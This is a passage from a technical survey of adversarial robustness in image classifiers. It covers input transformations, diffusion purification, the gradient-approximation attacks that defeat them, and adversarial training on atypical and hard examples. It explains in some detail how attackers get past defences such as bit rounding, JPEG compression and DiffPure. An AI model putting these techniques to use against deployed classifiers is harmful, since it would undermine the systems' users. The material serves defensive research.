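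Even without an attack, most of the networks struggled to recognise handwritten digits as foreign, although digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 pictures. The Xu network did so with an AUC of 94.3%, but the other five scored only between 60.2% and 77.7%. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy is poorly suited to this task because it reflects ambiguity between known classes better than a lack of knowledge. Attacks at 8/255 lowered these scores by a further 3 to 9 points, so most of the weakness did not come from the attack.

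## Input transformations

An input transformation alters every picture to try to destroy any perturbation, whereas a detector rejects suspicious pictures. If $g$ is the transformation and $f$ the network, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$ for a picture $x$.

### Rounding off colours

The simplest transformation in *Feature Squeezing* reduces the number of colour levels. The 256 levels of an ordinary image file take 8 bits per colour value. To keep only $i$ bits, the defender computes

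$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

for each value $x$ on the scale from 0 to 1. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, which lie 17 steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale.

For example, a pixel value of 153 is one of these levels. If an attacker adds 8, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the result is 161, which rounds back to 153 and removes the perturbation. If the attacker adds 12, the result is 165, which rounds up to 170, so the change grows from 12 steps to 17.

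Small changes can survive rounding too. A clean value of 158 rounds down to 153, but adding 8 gives 166, which rounds up to 170. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 8 moves about 47% of them to the next level, 17 steps away, so the average change is still 8. At this budget, rounding scrambles the perturbation more than it shrinks it. That can be enough to stop an attack, because networks usually tolerate scattered noise far better than a designed pattern of the same size.

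Coarser rounding erases larger changes but loses more detail. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a network's accuracy on clean ones fell only from 99.43% to 99.33% with a single bit per pixel. Photographs lose visible detail below 4 bits. An attacker who knows about one-bit rounding can exploit it by setting every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but after rounding the network receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

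### Smoothing

Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it, so an isolated extreme value disappears. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area. *Feature Squeezing* tested these methods against attacks made without knowledge of the defence. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network on 100 attacked pictures, and the last row gives its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The Carlini-Wagner attack has two versions, one that limits the $L_2$ distance and one that limits the number of altered pixels ($L_0$).

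| Attack | Average $L_2$ change | No defence | 4-bit colour | 2×2 median | Non-local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 2% | 72% | 83% | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.288 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| BIM | 0.368 | 8% | 29% | 56% | 46% |
| FGSM | 0.863 | 15% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 2.103 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| None | – | 94.84% | 93.11% | 89.29% | 91.18% |

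Among the attacks that spread their changes over most of the picture, the larger ones were harder to undo. The $L_0$ attack, which did not follow this pattern, altered only about 2% of the pixels, but changed some by 0.65, almost ten times the gap between 4-bit levels. Rounding could do little about changes that large, but the median filter removed them. So how a change is spread over the picture matters as well as its size, and no transformation here was best against every attack without also reducing accuracy on clean pictures the most.

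### What should survive a transformation

A rough inequality helps to predict which inputs a transformation will handle. Let $m$ be the margin of the clean picture, meaning how far the network's score for the right label exceeds the next highest. Let $d$ be the part of that margin lost when the transformation removes useful detail, and let $r$ be whatever remains of the attacker's push towards a wrong label. The transformed picture gets the right label if

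$$m > d + r$$

Real networks don't add these effects so neatly, but the inequality shows which quantities matter. Suppose a clean picture has $m = 10$ and $d = 2$, and the attacker stops just past the boundary with a push of 10.1. The transformation has to cut that push below 8, or by about a fifth. If $m = 3$ and $d$ is still 2, it has to cut a push of 3.1 below 1, or by about two-thirds. If the attacker pushes the first picture by 20 instead of stopping at 10.1, the transformation has to remove more than 60% of the push.

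How much of an adversarial perturbation remains after an input transformation depends partly on the perturbation's frequency content. Most transformations discard rapid variation between neighbouring pixels and keep gradual changes, so they should shrink a fine, noisy perturbation and let a smooth one through.

A benign input has $r = 0$ and keeps its label only if $m > d$. A benign picture with low PCS has a small margin, so even a gentle transformation may change its label. The same may happen to a picture whose class depends on fine detail, such as the coat that distinguishes one dog breed from another.

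In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) measured how close pictures remain to their original class after standard attacks. They attacked each adversarial example a second time, pushing it away from its wrong label until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack moved pictures by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.157, and a second attack with BIM needed only 0.0005 to restore the original label in every case. The method needs a detector to pick out adversarial inputs first, because it would give every benign input a wrong label.

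The second attack restored far fewer labels when the first attack changed the input more. When the first attack, FGSM, aimed at the network's second most likely label, the second attack restored about 96% of labels. When FGSM aimed at the third most likely label, the average change rose from 1.06 to 6.08 and the second attack restored 27% of labels.

However, adversarial examples close to the boundary are not always easy to recover. In the same study, JPEG compression recovered 40.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 but only 5.1% of those from the $L_\infty$ version of BIM, although both lay extremely close to the boundary. A transformation has to move the image towards the correct class, and discarding detail may not do so.

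### When squeezing works and the detector fails

*Feature Squeezing* detects adversarial examples by running the network on the original picture and on rounded or smoothed copies, and rejects the input if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Against eleven attacks made without knowledge of the defence, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms.

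Feature squeezing fell from 97.3% to 32.7% on the uncommon LeNet-5 inputs of Zhang and colleagues, mostly because of false alarms. These may occur because squeezing removes the noise. KuK changes each pixel by at most 0.3, so a black background pixel at 0 stays below 0.5 and a white one at 1 stays above it, and one-bit rounding would restore both exactly. The network might give the noisy digit 0.50 for "3" and 0.43 for "8", and the restored digit 0.99 for "3". Both answers are right, but the detector raises an alarm because the probabilities differ so much.

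The study doesn't state which squeezer it used on LeNet-5, but the counts of uncommon inputs allow a check. The table compares the measured success rate on the uncommon sets with that of a hypothetical detector that catches every adversarial example but also flags every benign input with low PCS.

| Network | Imagined detector | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 39.7% | 32.7% |
| NIN | 62.0% | 66.3% |
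| ResNet-20 | 57.4% | 63.7% |

The figures are within about seven points of each other on all three networks, which is consistent with the same inputs causing the errors but doesn't prove it. That would also explain why LeNet-5 did so much worse than the others, since 60% of its uncommon set were benign digits with low PCS. A system that returned the squeezed digit's label, instead of comparing the two predictions, might have handled many of them correctly.

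### JPEG, quilting and pixel deflection

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the highest-frequency patterns. People hardly notice the loss, but the rounding may also remove a perturbation made of fine noise.

Image quilting rebuilds the input picture from small patches of clean pictures in a database, choosing patches that resemble the input. None of the attacker's pixels reach the network, although the attacker can still influence which patches are chosen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that quilting lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. Another method drops random pixels and fills the gaps so that the picture varies as little as possible from one pixel to the next. This requires solving an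 optimisation problem for every input.

Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly in parts of the picture that matter less for its label, and then smooths the result. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so the picture changes little, but the replacements remove part of the attacker's pattern.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed quilting as a defence and compared several of these methods on ImageNet. The best defence stopped 60% of attacks by an adversary with partial knowledge and 90% of attacks by one with less knowledge. Zhang and colleagues took their "input transformation" defence from this work. On MobileNet, it lost 4.2 points on uncommon inputs, while pixel deflection lost 9.4.

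Those small falls hide errors on benign inputs. The MobileNet set had 305 benign examples and 90 adversarial ones, and input transformation classified about 261 of the 395 correctly. Even if it failed on all 90 adversarial examples, it must have mislabelled at least 44 benign ones. For pixel deflection the minimum is 33. These losses fit the inequality, because 235 of the 305 benign pictures had low PCS and therefore little margin.

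### Blocked and random gradients

Guo and colleagues credited the strength of their defences to two properties. The transformations were not differentiable, so an attacker could not compute a gradient through them, and they were random, so the attacker could not know exactly what the network would receive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that an attacker can work around both.

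Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and none at the jumps, so it gives the attacker nothing to follow. But a useful transformation leaves the picture nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the real defence in the forward direction and pretend, when computing the gradient, that $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

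where $\hat{x}$ is the current picture. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still lead to an adversarial example. The technique is called BPDA, for backward pass differentiable approximation. Against random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and so finds a change that works for most of them.

These techniques reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence from over 60% to 0%, at the smallest budget the group had considered. Other defences from the same 2018 conference also lost most of their accuracy. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable nearby picture, fell from 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. A defence that randomly resized and padded pictures fell to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if all ten random draws gave a wrong label. Seven of the nine defences examined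 relied on blocked or unstable gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the other two, and the attacks did not reduce its claimed robustness.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on compression, including newer methods that use neural networks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are learned compression models, and the version of CRDR in the table is designed to fill in realistic detail.

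| Compression | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | Attack uses the defence's gradients | Attack uses gradients of a stand-in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, realistic | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

JPEG looks like a good defence in the first two columns but fails in the last two. Attacks on Hyperprior failed when they used its exact gradients, and did equally badly when random noise replaced those gradients. Using gradients from the stand-in, a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

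CRDR held up best, which Räber and colleagues attribute to realism. Its reconstructions contain plausible invented detail, such as leaf texture, which keeps them close to natural pictures and helps cover the perturbation. But the attacks in the table ran for only ten steps. In a test on 5,000 pictures, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400. Realism did help, since the version without it fell to 7.7%. Putting CRDR in front of networks already trained to resist attack lowered the accuracy of every network they tested.

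### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. A defender can use one to clean an input. The program first adds random noise to the picture $x$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original remains. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the attacker's small perturbation, and the model should rebuild a natural picture of the same object. If there is too little noise, the perturbation survives, and if there is too much, the model may rebuild a different object.

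The best-known version, DiffPure, seemed highly robust at first. It is hard to attack because computing the gradient through its many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the added noise changes every time. *DiffAttack* (2023) computed the gradient in segments and cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in how earlier work computed these gradients. For example, some programs rounded time steps differently in the forward and backward directions. With corrected gradients and a single purification of each attacked image, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05%.

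They also questioned purifying each picture only once, since each run adds different noise and can give a different result. They purified each picture ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet, and scored the results in two ways. The stricter rule counts an attack as successful if any copy gets the wrong label, while majority voting uses the most common label. GDMP in the table is another diffusion defence, and the budgets for the first two columns are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

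| Defence | One wrong copy is enough | Majority vote | Majority vote, low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 16.8% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |

The one-wrong-copy rule is harsh. If each purified copy of a picture has a 10% chance of a wrong label, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is about 65%. The rule suits systems where an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, such as a spam filter, but it exaggerates the weakness of systems that allow only one try. Majority voting is fairer to the defence, but DiffPure still scores below 40% under it. Each figure comes from only 256 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

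The attack in the last column tests the prediction about frequency. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine noise that the purifier's own noise can mask. Kassis and colleagues instead passed the picture through a chain of adjustable filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The resulting changes vary smoothly across the picture, and they survived purification almost every time. The attack limits a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person, rather than the $L_\infty$ distance, so its results don't contradict claims about robustness at 8/255, which don't cover changes like these. Even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.78%.

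Kassis and colleagues argue that purification has a weakness that better engineering of the same design won't remove. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can target it instead of the classifier, steering it into producing a picture that the classifier mislabels.

Evaluations of purification still vary in quality. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a newer defence, acknowledges evidence that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. Kassis and colleagues also used AutoAttack, and measured very low robustness. The accuracy of the gradients and the number of purified copies seem to matter more than which attack is used.

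### Pictures that dissolve and keep their label

All the attacks so far change the label and keep the picture recognisable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed both conditions. The altered picture $x'$ has to satisfy

$$D(x, x') > \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original and $y$ is the original, correct label. The attack lowers the network's error on that label while a second rule pushes the picture at least $\epsilon$ away from where it started. On CIFAR-10, the objects dissolve into coloured noise as $\epsilon$ grows, and the network remains almost 100% confident in the original label.

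Five people looked at some of these pictures. They identified 85% of the unaltered ones but only 8% of the most altered ones, at an $L_2$ distance of about 16, and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the latter. They made only 12 judgements at that distance, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Borji then repeated the attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks, adapting it to account for each defence. The last column gives the share of pictures that kept their label at the largest distance.

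| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD attack | Dissolved pictures that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG | 78% | 11% | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 45% | 100% |

Borji also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. It reduced the attack's success rate at small distances, but the rate recovered at larger ones. The noise also greatly reduced accuracy on clean pictures because the underlying network had not learned to cope with it, so this result is weak evidence about how well smoothing works when done properly.

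Borji reports almost no correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to this attack, but the attack succeeded nearly every time on every network, so resistance varied too little for a correlation to show much. Borji's table gives better evidence that the two are unrelated, since adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 45% but made no difference on the dissolved pictures.

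This is not very surprising. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label when a picture changes slightly, but these pictures have changed so much that the network should drop the label. Input transformations can't solve this either, because a classifier without a "no answer" option has to give noise some label. Whether the original label is wrong is debatable, since the picture no longer shows anything.

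It would be sensible to refuse to label the dissolved CIFAR-10 pictures, so detectors are the relevant defence. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the pictures. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at first, but none after Borji added that distance to the attacker's objective, and at least 99% of the pictures still kept their label.

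## Adversarial training on atypical and hard examples

The 2020 test of seven defences left out adversarial training, although it was one of the few methods whose claimed robustness held up against the adaptive attacks of 2018. Adversarially trained networks have much lower robust accuracy on images that are unusual for their class than on the test set as a whole. Some of this gap comes from how researchers select the unusual images, and some from the training itself.

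### The training loop

Adversarial training adjusts a network to reduce its loss $L$ on the worst version of each training picture within the budget. Nobody can find that worst version exactly, so the trainer approximates it with an altered picture $x'$, which PGD produces by repeating the step

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x' + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}L)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls every pixel value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$ and ten steps with $a = 2/255$.

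Each weight update then takes ten extra gradient calculations, so training is roughly ten times slower than ordinary training. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed 47 hours on one graphics card for 200 passes over CIFAR-10. TRADES, a popular variant, splits the loss into the error on the clean image and a penalty for changing the prediction when the image is attacked.

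The training objective weights every training image equally, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified over 99% of its training images without an attack and 85% under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 57% without an attack and 22% under attack.

### Memorisation and influence scores

A network can fit a picture because it resembles others in its class or because the network has memorised its label. For a training picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorisation score separates the two by measuring what happens when the picture is missing from the training set $D$:

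$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is a trained network and $A$ is the training procedure. Because training is random, the score is a difference between two probabilities, each taken over many trained networks. Suppose 95% of networks label a photograph of a hairless cat correctly when it is in their training set, but only 30% do when it is left out. The photograph's score is 0.65. A photograph of an ordinary furry cat might score 0.01.

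The influence score applies the same comparison to a test picture $x'_j$ with label $y'_j$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}\big[f(x'_j)=y'_j\big] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}\big[f(x'_j)=y'_j\big]$$

A high value means that networks get the test picture right largely because they saw training picture $i$. The two usually look alike.

Calculating these scores exactly would require retraining the network for every picture removed. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) introduced estimates that need less computation. Counting how often a network mislabels a picture during a single training run takes even less, and can be used as a substitute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between this count and a measure that requires training many networks.

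*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* treats a training picture as atypical if its memorisation score exceeds 0.15. Over 10% of training pictures in CIFAR-10, over 40% in CIFAR-100 and over half in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are atypical by this definition. A test picture is atypical if an atypical training picture has an influence above 0.15 on it. The typical test set contains only pictures that ordinary networks label correctly at least 80% of the time and on which no atypical training picture has an influence above 0.02.

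A high memorisation score can also mean that the label is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a lobster on a cluttered background and a crab labelled "lobster". A network can fit either image only by memorising it, but the lobster image is useful for training, while the crab image needs a correct label.

### Atypical pictures in the 2021 experiments

In the 2021 study, two networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 learned the atypical training pictures almost perfectly. Clean accuracy on the atypical test pictures rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed near 10% throughout training. The study's explanation is that robustness takes many more examples to learn than clean accuracy, and a rare kind of bird or plate may have only one or two.

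Part of the difference between typical and atypical pictures comes from how they were selected. Ordinary networks are good at the typical test set by definition, and each atypical test picture depends heavily on one training picture. A fairer measure is therefore the share of correctly labelled pictures that stay correct under attack. At the point in training with the highest clean accuracy, the PGD network had 88.3% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy on typical pictures, so it kept 58% of its correct answers under attack. On atypical pictures it had 40.1% and 8.3%, so it kept only 21%. On Tiny ImageNet at 4/255, the network with the best robust accuracy kept 87% of its correct answers on typical pictures and 23% on atypical ones. Atypical benign pictures are thus easier to attack even when the network labels them correctly.

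Training on atypical pictures also made adversarially trained networks less accurate on typical ones. The study trained networks on all the typical pictures in CIFAR-100 and either none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. Adding all the atypical pictures lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on typical test pictures from 92% to 85% and its robust accuracy from 52% to 44%. Adding them in ordinary training caused no such loss.

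One suggested cause is that some atypical pictures resemble another class. An odd plate in CIFAR-100 looks like an apple, and a network that memorises it may start to confuse the two classes. As evidence, the study reports that the average distance between the internal representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as atypical pictures were added. But the formula it gives for this distance is for cosine similarity, which rises as representations become more alike, so the figures support the explanation only if the printed formula is wrong.

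These networks are now well behind the best. The most robust CIFAR-100 network in Bunzel's comparison has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, but Bunzel doesn't report typical and atypical pictures separately. We therefore can't tell from the 2021 figures how large the gap is for current networks.

### Why an attack makes hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues study "hard" examples, the images that a network mislabels most often during training. They argue that attacks add more difficulty to these images than to easy ones.

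Their argument uses a linear classifier with two classes. For a correctly labelled picture at distance $d$ from the decision boundary, the pull on the weights during training is proportional to

$$\sigma(-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ reduces a picture's distance to the boundary from $d$ to $d-\epsilon$. With a budget of 1, the pull of a hard picture at distance 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50, and that of an easy picture at distance 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between the two pulls always widens if the budget is smaller than the average of the two distances. The proof compares pictures on a fixed network and takes "hard" to mean close to the boundary, so it doesn't cover how the boundary moves during training.

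Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the prediction. Lee and colleagues trained networks with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and measured the average error on the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. The error was small on the easy images at every budget but grew substantially with the budget on the hard ones.

The timing of the drop in robust accuracy also points to hard examples. Trainers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, late in training, and in these runs they cut it after 100 passes through the training data. The network then began to fit the hard pictures under attack, and its robust accuracy on the test set began to fall quickly. Its accuracy on the easy training pictures did not change.

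### A toy model of memorisation

Lee and colleagues use an artificial problem to explain the drop. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature. The features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the table gives their averages.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example, in training | Hard example, in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many of these) | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
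| Memorisation | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The attacker can shift each feature by $\epsilon$, with $\beta\eta < \epsilon < \eta$. A shift of that size reverses the average of a non-robust feature but not that of a robust one, so adversarial training gives the non-robust features a weight of zero. During training, the memorisation feature looks as reliable as the robust one. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, the weights come out as

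$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

On a new hard example, the memorisation feature still points weakly towards the right label, so it improves clean accuracy. Under attack, it points towards the wrong label on average, and robust accuracy falls below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This matches the 2021 results on atypical images, where memorisation raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy low.

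The toy model is less convincing about harm to normal examples. Lee and colleagues prove that accuracy on normal examples falls as $n$ grows, but the proof assumes a fixed, nonzero constant term $b$ in the classifier. The two classes are mirror images, so the best value of $b$ is zero, and hard examples then have no effect on normal ones. Even when $b$ is not zero, the effect is small. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weight on the robust feature is still 0.97.

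### What happens without the hard examples

Lee and colleagues also removed pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and tested the resulting networks on the usual 10,000 test pictures. They attacked the networks with A³, an automated attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
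| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

After the hardest fifth of the training pictures was removed, the model correctly classified 156 more test pictures under attack but 249 fewer unaltered ones. Removing the easiest fifth instead lowered the number correct under attack by 209 and did not lower it on unaltered pictures.

Another experiment left the 5,000 hardest pictures out of training and then attacked them. Robust accuracy on these pictures was about 0%, compared with up to 100% when the network had trained on them. A network adversarially trained on only the 10,000 hardest pictures reached 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy on the test set, while one trained on only the 10,000 easiest reached 61.63% and 39.56%. With ordinary training, the hardest and easiest sets gave similar clean accuracies of 77.60% and 78.46%, respectively.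 The hard pictures are therefore useful for ordinary training, but little of what a network learns from them withstands an attack at 8/255.

### Hardness measured by the input gradient

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, measure hardness without counting errors. They use the average input gradient norm over the $N$ passes of a training run:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L_i(x,y)\big\|_2$$

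$L_i$ is the loss at pass $i$. A high value means that small changes to the image repeatedly changed the loss by a lot. On CIFAR-10, images with low values lie near the centre of their class in the network's last hidden layer, while images with high values lie at the edges, mixed with other classes.

Ramesh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 pictures in order of hardness, using networks with ordinary training. As hardness rose, accuracy under attack fell almost linearly on the training set and also fell on the test set. The perturbation budget was 8/2550, about 0.8 of one step in an image file's pixel values, so rounding to whole steps could erase the change.

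They then ran adversarial training on only the easiest pictures and compared the result with training on a random selection of the same size. The table gives the results for a test budget of 8/255.

| Data set | Share kept | Easiest: clean | Easiest: robust | Random: clean | Random: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 68.05% | 38.71% | 66.94% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79.45% | 48.01% | 78.07% | 46.27% |
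| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 39.12% | 19.90% | 34.72% | 14.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 50.25% | 25.53% | 47.54% | 22.40% |

In adversarial training, the easiest pictures gave better clean and robust accuracy than a random selection in every comparison. In ordinary training, they mostly gave worse clean accuracy. With 60% of CIFAR-10, for example, the easiest pictures gave 89.57% and a random selection gave 93.30%. This fits the 2021 finding that atypical pictures harm accuracy on typical ones only in adversarial training. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on all the pictures, so we can't tell from it whether dropping the hard ones is better than keeping them.

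### How much follows from the definition of "hard"

The 0% figure for the hard pictures left out of training mostly follows from how Lee and colleagues chose them. The full network fails on about 48% of test pictures under attack. If it failed equally often on training pictures it had never seen, it would fail on about 24,000 of the 50,000. The 5,000 that a network most often gets wrong, even while training on them, would almost certainly be among those 24,000.

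The 0% shows only that any robust features in hard pictures are too weak to survive at 8/255, though Lee and colleagues take it as evidence that there are none. When they trained on the 10,000 hardest pictures with a budget of 2/255, the network reached 22.54% robust accuracy, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing.

The input gradient has a similar problem, because an image with a large gradient is vulnerable almost by definition. FGSM and PGD follow this gradient, and a small $L_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

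The pruning results are better evidence because the test set stayed the same while the training set changed. The same is true of an experiment in which Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest pictures random labels. Robust accuracy fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to it. Clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31%. Removing the same pictures instead raised robust accuracy to 48.81%. These three robust accuracies are lower than those in the pruning table, probably because they were measured at the end of training, after test robustness had already dropped.

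However, an image can be hard even if it is typical of its class. For example, a network may often confuse a standard cat with a dog. Lee and colleagues found that the hard images in CIFAR-10 came mostly from five classes: birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. To check the effect of class, they trained networks with TRADES after removing the hardest tenth of each class instead of the hardest tenth overall.

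| Measure of hardness | No removal | Hardest tenth overall | Hardest tenth of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors during training | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.22% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.08% | 54.45% | 54.01% |
| Size of the error vector | 54.08% | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| Accuracy when left out of training | 54.08% | 54.25% | 53.97% |

Nearly all the gain in robust accuracy disappears when every class loses the same number of images. Removing atypical members of each class had little effect here, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing the network fewer images of the difficult classes. The gains are also small, at most 56 test images in 10,000, and the paper does not report how much they vary across repeated runs.

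### Pruning, reweighting and softer labels

Pruning is the simplest remedy, but the right amount is hard to know in advance. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the images, then declined. At smaller budgets, the gain was smaller and accuracy peaked at a different pruning fraction.

Pruning may also be unnecessary when there is enough data. The most robust networks are now trained on millions of extra images made by generative models. *PUMA* (2024) reports that removing difficult samples from such training sets lowers accuracy and no longer improves robustness. That would make sense if rare kinds of image do harm mainly because there are so few of them.

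Reweighting keeps the hard pictures but reduces their effect. The 2021 study proposed benign adversarial training (BAT), which targets atypical pictures that the network assigns to a wrong class with high confidence. If $q$ is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class for the attacked picture, the picture's weight in the loss is

$$w = e^{-\alpha q}$$

when the picture is atypical and the network gets it wrong, and 1 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the weight is 0.45. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of different classes apart. The table compares BAT with other methods on CIFAR-100, including MART, which also weights pictures unequally. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD.

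| Method | Atypical | Typical | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, stopped at best robust accuracy | 29.5% / 7.7% | 90.6% / 59.0% | 56.9% / 27.4% |
| PGD, stopped at best clean accuracy | 40.1% / 8.3% | 88.3% / 51.0% | 57.8% / 21.9% |
| MART | 25.3% / 10.1% | 85.3% / 62.2% | 51.8% / 30.4% |
| TRADES | 37.3% / 10.9% | 88.9% / 57.1% | 56.6% / 26.9% |
| BAT, $\alpha = 1$ | 36.3% / 8.7% | 92.3% / 58.8% | 59.5% / 27.3% |

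The first two rows show that stopping early to avoid memorisation lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 points overall, but by 10.6 points on atypical pictures. BAT recovers most of that loss and keeps nearly all the robustness on typical pictures. No method exceeds 11% robust accuracy on atypical pictures. MART has the highest overall robust accuracy under PGD but the lowest clean accuracy on atypical pictures, so choosing a method by its overall robust accuracy could favour the one that is least accurate on unusual benign inputs.

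Lee and colleagues propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). It counts each picture's errors over the first 90 passes and rescales the counts to a score $S_i$ between 0 and 1. The label for picture $i$ then gives the true class a probability of

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)S_i$$

and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the easiest picture keeps its full label, the hardest gets 0.5 for the true class, and one with a score of 0.4 gets 0.8. The table shows robust accuracy under A³ for networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10.

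| Remedy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Lower weight for harder pictures | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| Equal label smoothing for all pictures | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |

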